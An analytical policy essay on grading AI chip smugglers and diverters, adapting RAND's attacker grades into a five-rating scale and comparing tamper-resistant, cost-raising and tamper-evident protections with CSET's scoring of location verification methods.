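A smuggler's money is a better guide to what they might try next than the methods they have used so far, though it doesn't guarantee that they can find capable engineers or that an attack will work. These margins also suggest that the extra costs CSET expects from location verification would have to be large to put every smuggler out of business.

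### Who should get the grade?

RAND grades an operation, which is simple when one group plans and carries out a theft, but diverters divide the work. In the Super Micro case, insiders allegedly secured the supply, Company-1 lent its name, a logistics company repacked the servers, and brokers found the customers. None of them needed to know how to use or attack a chip.

Epoch AI found that all known diversion cases went through middlemen, and estimates that middlemen handle about 82% of smuggled chips. Most of the Chinese sellers in press reports also said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The same broker can serve very different customers. The $120 million order that Nvidia inspected was for an electrical appliance company, while one university in C4ADS's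 *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) has supplied a ship design institute that ultimately belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer.

A broker with no technical skill may therefore sell to a buyer with an excellent laboratory. Grading such a chain by its weakest member would put it at OC1 and badly understate the danger to the chip. This grade is more useful to investigators, who need to catch only one careless person to learn about the rest. For example, cameras filmed Sun with a hair dryer during one of the least technical parts of the operation.

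**Grading a group by its strongest member** is safer for a chip designer, but it can overstate the threat. If any chip might reach a Chinese state laboratory, every sale to a reseller in Malaysia would have to count as OC5, and the grade would no longer distinguish one sale from another. The laboratory may also not want to help, or may have time for only a few chips.

Surprisingly, this method can also understate the threat, because a strong laboratory may be bad at getting chips. Take these invented chances of success:

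| | Gets the chips out | Defeats the key's protection | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broker alone** | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| **Laboratory alone** | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| **Broker and laboratory together** | 80% | 60% | 48% |

Together they are eight times as likely to succeed as the laboratory alone. RAND's scoring would give each a 1 and the pair a 3.

**Grading the whole chain** captures this and is closest to RAND's own idea of an operation, but it is hard to add up the members' capacities. Forty brokers and freight agents with $5 million between them would rank as OC4 by headcount and budget, but might not include anyone who could open a chip. The chain should get credit for a skill only if someone in it has that skill and will use it on the chips.

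A verifier also rarely knows the whole chain in advance. An exporter may know the reseller but not the buyer three sales later, and brokers can find new partners for each shipment. Any grade given at export is therefore a guess about who might join later.

Location verification would make the members depend on each other for longer, because someone would have to keep a computer running near the chip's declared location to answer challenges with the extracted key. A shell company that disappears after one shipment can't do that, so the buyer would need a partner who stays in business, keeps the computer running and can explain the missing chips to an inspector.

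## What would a scale for diverted chips need, and what protection would follow?

RAND's grades measure reasonably well how much effort it takes to find an attack. A scale for diverted chips could keep them for that purpose and rate the diverter's other strengths and limits separately. The scale proposed below is new and untested. It draws on the published schemes and the known smuggling cases, and its dividing lines are rough choices.

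### A candidate scale with five ratings

| Rating | What it measures | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time effort** | The people, skill, money and tools behind the best attack the diverter can get | OC1 to OC5 |
| **Per-chip cost** | The most the diverter can spend on attacking each further chip | Low (under $1,000), medium ($1,000 to $20,000), high (over $20,000) |
| **Time and specimens** | How long the diverter can study the chip, and how many chips it can afford to ruin | Short (weeks, one or two chips), medium (months, up to 30 chips), long (years, more than 30 chips) |
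| **Need to stay hidden** | How long the diversion has to go unnoticed | None, until the sale, for as long as the chips run |
| **State protection** | What the local government does about it | None, tolerance, active help |

The OC grade no longer includes time, prior access or legal cover. A diverter always has access, and the other ratings already include time and legal cover, so keeping those two in the grade would count them twice. A three-person workshop in a tolerant country can then stay at OC2 and get a separate rating for state protection.

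The OC grade also applies to the best attack a diverter can get, whoever developed it. A reseller that buys a finished tool from a skilled laboratory gets the laboratory's grade for one-time effort but keeps its own ratings for everything else. Ratings need regular review because, if the tool is published, the grade of every diverter who can use it goes up the same day.

The five ratings aren't added into a total, because a diverter has to meet every condition at once. A million dollars is little use to a diverter who must deliver the chips next week, and neither is having three years to work if they can't risk ruining a single chip. ENISA's method for smartcards does add points, so difficulty in one respect can make up for ease in another.

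A diverter who can carry out an attack may still not want to. If the attack has a one-time cost of F and a per-chip cost of v, and each diverted chip brings in a gain of g, the attack pays only when the number of chips, n, is large enough:

**n > F / (g − v)**

The two hypothetical attacks from earlier show how much this matters. Attack A costs $1 million upfront plus $200 per chip, and attack B costs $50,000 upfront plus $20,000 per chip. The gains below are the margins on two deals in Epoch AI's list, before freight and other costs.

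| Gain per chip | Attack A pays from | Attack B pays from |
|---|---|---|
| $26,500 | 39 chips | 8 chips |
| $10,400 | 99 chips | Never |

A dealer with 20 chips would have no use for attack A at either margin, even with $1 million in the bank.

### Three invented diverters

Consider three diverters who all face ping-based location verification:

- **A small reseller** has two employees and 20 chips. It plans to sell the chips within a month and close.
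- **A broker network** has 40 members in several countries and a laboratory it can hire. It wants to supply 5,000 chips to Chinese customers who will use them for years.
- **A state programme** gets 20,000 chips through intermediaries for a government data centre, and has its own semiconductor laboratory.

| | Small reseller | Broker network | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-time effort** | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
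| **Per-chip cost** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Time and specimens** | Short | Medium | Long |
| **Need to stay hidden** | Until the sale | For as long as the chips run | None for the programme, though its suppliers may need to |
| **State protection** | None | None for the brokers, tolerance for the buyers | Active help |
| **Likely response to the checks** | Sells the chips before anyone installs them | Extracts the attestation keys and answers from a computer near the declared site | Runs the chips offline, or extracts the keys |
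| **What the verifier receives** | No reply | Correct replies | No reply, or correct replies |

A diverter with a higher OC grade doesn't necessarily call for a stronger chip, though the grades alone would seem to suggest it. Only the broker network (OC3) has to defeat the chip's security. The reseller (OC1) can ignore the checks because it will have gone by the time anyone notices the missed ones, and the state programme (OC5) can ignore them because it doesn't mind if the verifier knows its chips are missing. Better protection for the attestation key would therefore hinder the broker network but might make no difference to the other two.

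The state programme can ignore the checks only while it doesn't need its suppliers again. Missing replies from 20,000 chips would lead investigators to the intermediaries, so a programme that wants a second shipment has a reason to use its laboratory to help them defeat the checks. The verifier would then face an OC5 attack on behalf of intermediaries who need to stay hidden, and checks that expose them would be more valuable.

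The broker network also shows why the per-chip cost needs its own rating. Using attack A on 5,000 chips would cost:

**$1 million + 5,000 × $200 = $2 million**

The network's total spending puts it at OC4. But a network that attacked only one chip would need the same engineers and would spend almost exactly RAND's limit for OC3, so the extra money pays for more chips without adding any skill.

### The case for a single number

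Five ratings are much harder to share than one. With five OC grades and three bands for each of the other ratings, the number of possible profiles is:

**5 × 3⁴ = 405**

Nobody could write 405 sets of security requirements, and two officials rating the same diverter would often disagree about at least one of the five ratings. A label like "OC3", by contrast, is short enough to use in a contract or a company policy.

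Nevo and colleagues at RAND made this trade deliberately, combining several qualities in one scale because companies and policymakers need a series of steps they can tie security requirements to. Several AI companies had already published policies that match safeguards to what a model can do. Outsiders can judge such policies only if everyone understands the security terms the same way. RAND also worried that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its company.

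That defence is strong when an attacker's qualities rise together. An operation with 1,000 people usually has more money, skill and infrastructure than one with ten, so a single grade loses little. It's weaker for diverters, who are often strong in one quality and weak in another. The Super Micro defendants allegedly handled $2.5 billion worth of servers but fooled inspectors with a tool as simple as a hair dryer. A chip designer or an inspector couldn't tell from a single grade what to do about them.

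Most of the 405 profiles will probably never occur, though. A regulator could pick three or four reference profiles, give them plain names and publish the ratings behind each name. "Broker network" is as easy to say as "OC3", so this would keep most of the benefit of a short label, and an engineer could look up how many chips the network can ruin and how much it can spend on each one. The regulator would still have to add a profile when investigators found a diverter unlike any of them, and some officials would use the names without reading the ratings.

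### Why a chip's protection has to be chosen early

RAND matched each grade of attacker to a security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their version of the framework descriptive, not prescriptive. It describes the protection an organisation would probably need if it wanted to secure a certain insight against an adversary of a certain capability. A chip maker could similarly ask what protection it would probably need against a broker network.

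An AI company can act on the answer gradually. If it has reached SL2 and decides that it needs SL3, it can add another layer of security next month and go on using the same model. A chip keeps its circuits for life. O'Gara and colleagues expect that major changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production. Here is an invented timetable:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The maker chooses the level of protection |
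| 2030 | The first chips go on sale |
| 2032 | The maker sells the last ones |
| 2035 | Customers retire the last ones, after three years of use |

The maker would have to decide in 2027 which attackers the chip should withstand in 2035, when the grades may mean something quite different. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the methods chip factories use to find faults also help attackers. AI could also shorten the expert work. Newer chips help the defender because their smaller features and additional metal layers make the right circuit harder to find. A cautious maker would still design for stronger attackers than those it expects on the day of sale.

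A government can avoid part of the problem by matching customers to chips. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS and other US agencies grant a "High Security" certificate. Exporters could sell additional chips, up to an adjustable limit of 1,700, only if those chips had the certificate. The proposal's goals include knowing whether chips have moved to restricted regions and enforcing the export rules. Under this system, a maker that chose weak protection in 2027 would lose some sales in 2030, but nobody would have to redesign a chip already on the market.

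This helps only if the buyer keeps the chips. A diverted chip ends up with someone the exporter didn't intend to supply, so the certificate has to suit the likely last owner as well as the first.

The Chip Security Act gives chipmakers little reason to plan so far ahead. The March 2026 version, as Rehman quotes it, calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Read literally, this wording covers what existing chips can do and doesn't oblige anyone to build stronger hardware for the next generation.

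### What can still change after the sale

Makers and regulators can still strengthen the system around a chip once somebody has bought it.

| What changes | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmware** | Adds location verification to existing chips and fixes some flaws | The owner can refuse it, and it can't repair circuits |
| **Revoked keys** | Stops a stolen key from vouching for a chip | The chip keeps computing |
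| **Inspections** | Can become more frequent, less predictable or more thorough | Needs staff and permission to enter |
| **Server placement** | Shortens the route from honest chips, so fewer of them fail the timing test | Doesn't help if the key has left the chip |
| **Added hardware** | Puts a guard processor or a sealed casing around an existing chip | The owner has to hand over the machine |

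A firmware update could add ping-based checks to existing chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary prototype has already worked on the H100. An owner who doesn't install the update can't answer the checks, and the regulator can treat that as a warning sign. The regulator therefore doesn't need to force the update onto every chip.

Revocation works well for a few stolen keys but badly for a flaw that affects a whole generation of chips. If diverters learned to extract the key from any chip of one model, the verifier could revoke every key of that model, but honest customers would lose their proof of location too. If it revoked none, a correct reply would no longer prove where a chip was. In either case, the verifier would have to rely on inspections until owners replaced the chips, which could take years.

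Inspections are the easiest protection to strengthen quickly, if someone funds them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, even the $450 million that the US administration requested for BIS for 2027 would not fully make up its shortage of resources. They suggest using private auditors, but no system for accrediting them exists yet. Rehman criticises the bill for allowing merely "periodic" inspections, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence first, though a rule could fix this with a few words.

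*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues more broadly that giving inspectors more access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. That would work with today's chips, however weak their keys, but only where the owner lets the inspectors in.

The same work describes adding a secondary processor beside an existing chip, and estimates that one such design would take less than two years to develop and test. O'Gara and colleagues also consider additions to existing chips especially valuable, because factories keep producing chips without the new protections. But a sealed casing around an AI chip has to let out hundreds of watts of heat, and it makes the parts inside harder to repair.

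A casing that erases keys when it detects an intruder may also react to nothing. Suppose each casing raises a false alarm once in 100 years on average. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that gives:

**10,000 / 100 = 100 false alarms a year**

At the replacement rate cited earlier, ordinary faults would affect only about 45 chips a year, so even a very reliable casing could more than triple the number of chips that need attention.

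### Resist the attack

Designers can aim for protection that the attacker can't defeat, that costs too much to defeat, or that shows when somebody has defeated it.

Resisting the attack is the easiest of the three aims to understand and the hardest to prove. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some, but not all, relevant attackers can afford. Both definitions depend on a list of relevant attackers and their budgets, so the terms mean little without a scale. The same casing could be tamper-proof for a maker that worries about small resellers but only tamper-resistant for one that worries about states.

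No public test shows that any current AI chip could protect its key against a determined state laboratory. Protections for smartcards have a longer record, but smartcard chips use little power and give off little heat. O'Gara and colleagues think adapting these protections to AI chips may take substantial work.

### Make the attack cost more than it gains

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worth having even if some people can evade it, as long as evasion becomes more costly. For a diverter who wants money, the protection succeeds when:

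**F/n + v > g**

Large diverters can spread the one-time cost, F, over many chips. With 10,000 chips, a $1 million attack adds only $100 to the cost of each. The one-time cost would have to reach $265 million to cancel a gain of $26,500 per chip on its own. A maker who wants to deter large diversion should therefore concentrate on raising the per-chip cost, v. For the broker network, which gains $10,400 per chip, any v above $10,200 would turn attack A into a loss.

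Makers could also vary the design. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building important parts of a chip from reconfigurable circuits, so that an attack on one version fails on the others. Suppose 5,000 diverted chips came in ten versions and each version needed its own $1 million attack. The average cost per chip would rise from $400 to:

**10 × $1 million / 5,000 + $200 = $2,200**

That is more than five times as much, but only about a fifth of the network's gain. The ten attacks would probably also share some work, which would lower the figure.

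The economic standard has two weaknesses. Success can undermine it, because if smuggled chips become scarce, buyers will pay more for them and g will rise. It also assumes the diverter is trying to make a profit. A state that wants a chip for military research may value it at far more than the market price, and a designer has no publicly known figure for how much more.

### Make the attack leave evidence

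For states, Ansari prefers making tampering evident to making chips resist it, because a state laboratory could probably defeat the protection of any one chip. The aim is for inspectors to be able to find traces of tampering afterwards, so that a government that cheats has to worry about each inspection.

The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses measures such as cameras in tamper-indicating housings so that any diversion of nuclear material is likely to be detected. For chips, Ansari suggests looking for evidence by inspection, by checking a chip register for mismatches, and by cutting chips open to examine their layers.

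O'Gara and colleagues call protection tamper-evident only if an inspector can notice an attack quickly and cheaply. A seal on the casing would qualify, while laboratory analysis that destroys the chip by cutting it open would not, even though it might catch attackers who had replaced the seal.

Better measurement could give inspectors an intermediate option. *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They’ve Been Tampered With* (Horansky, 2026) describes radio-frequency fingerprinting, which could help stop buyers from unknowingly accepting a substandard device. O'Gara and colleagues discuss sending radio waves through the inside of a sealed casing, because a breach would probably change how the waves reflect.

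Evidence can deter chip diversion only if inspectors can look for it. The IAEA inspects states with their consent, as Ansari acknowledges, but China has not agreed to let US inspectors search its data centres for smuggled chips.

Inspections can miss secret activity even when a state has consented to them. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to look at a broad range of information about each state. A chip inspector who visited only declared data centres could likewise find every seal intact and miss smuggled chips running elsewhere.

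Some attacks also leave nothing for an inspector to find. The software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan didn't require anyone to open the machine. A laboratory that ruins 30 chips while developing a software attack can throw them away, and the thousands it attacks afterwards will look untouched.

Some evidence of tampering can be detected remotely. O'Gara and colleagues describe casings whose tiny manufacturing differences generate the key. Opening the casing changes those differences, so the chip can no longer produce the key, even if it was unpowered at the time. The verifier would notice that the chip had stopped answering, but the chip could still run offline. If the chip also needed the key to start, as they suggest, opening the casing would disable it.

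The standards would suit the invented diverters as follows:

| Diverter | Most suitable standard | Chosen at design | Added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small reseller** | Cost more than it gains | A separate key in every chip | Checks on the customer, and a deadline for each chip's first reply |
| **Broker network** | Cost more than it gains | Key storage that is expensive to defeat on every chip | Random return requests, and revocation of stolen keys |
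| **State programme that admits inspectors** | Leave evidence | A tamper-evident casing | Unannounced inspections, including a search for undeclared sites |
| **State programme that refuses inspectors** | Resist the attack | A chip that stops without regular permission and erases its key if opened | Very little |

Unlike SL1 to SL5, these measures don't form a scale in which each level includes everything below it. Making a chip difficult for even a state laboratory to tamper with would do nothing to vet a reseller's customers, and a tamper-evident casing is far more useful in a country where inspectors can reach the chips. The choice of standard therefore depends less on the diverter's OC grade than on whether the diverter wants money and whether inspectors have access.

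### CSET's alternative: score the methods

CSET's 2026 study scores location verification methods instead of attackers. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The study rejected mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, satellite positioning and estimates from the surrounding network.

This lets an exporter use a method that has passed even if it can't grade a chip's eventual owner. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all the criteria.

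Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that the rejected methods all fall short on security, and that some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. The security criterion alone would therefore have picked the same two methods. Whether a method is secure depends on who is trying to defeat it, so the list could change if the comparison assumed a different attacker.

Other researchers have drawn up a different list. CSET rejects mail-in inspections on security grounds. Avellar and Grunewald give their highest rating for effectiveness to random return requests, which also require the owner to send in a chip. Some of the difference may be because the return requests have a deadline of only a day or two and staff trained to spot replicas. The two teams may also have had different cheats in mind, since a state laboratory might be able to make a convincing replica that a small reseller would struggle to produce.

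In CSET's cost simulations, physical inspections never outperformed ping-based checks. That is strong support for starting with ping-based checks, at least against diverters who leave the key in the chip. For any method:

**Cost per diverted chip found = total cost / (diverted chips × share found)**

Here is an invented example with 20,000 diverted chips and $10 million to spend on either method:

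| | Share found | Cost per chip found |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical inspections** | 10% | $5,000 |
| **Ping-based checks, all keys safe** | 50% | $1,000 |
| **Ping-based checks, 90% of the diverted chips' keys copied** | 5% | $10,000 |

If the keys are safe, ping-based checks are five times as cost-effective as inspections. If diverters have copied the keys of 90% of the chips and answer correctly for them, inspections become twice as cost-effective as ping-based checks, because an inspector can still see that a chip is missing. The two methods are equally cost-effective when diverters have copied 80% of the keys. The ranking can therefore depend on how capable the diverters are, which doesn't contradict CSET's result.

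Feldgoise acknowledged to Tavenner that ping-based checks have serious limitations. CSET proposes supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. Feldgoise also said the aim of enforcement is to disrupt large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling would be impossible. Forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion should deter some of them, but Feldgoise thinks no one can know how many.

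CSET's approach is easier to use than a scale of attackers for a regulator deciding what to require of exporters next year. A chip designer still needs the scale, because a laboratory can test whether a chip is secure only if it has a budget, a deadline and a supply of chips it can destroy. The two approaches could be combined by giving each method a separate security score for each reference profile. Ping-based checks would score well against a cloud company that can't extract keys. Their score against a broker network would have to stay blank until a laboratory with the network's budget had tried to extract a key.
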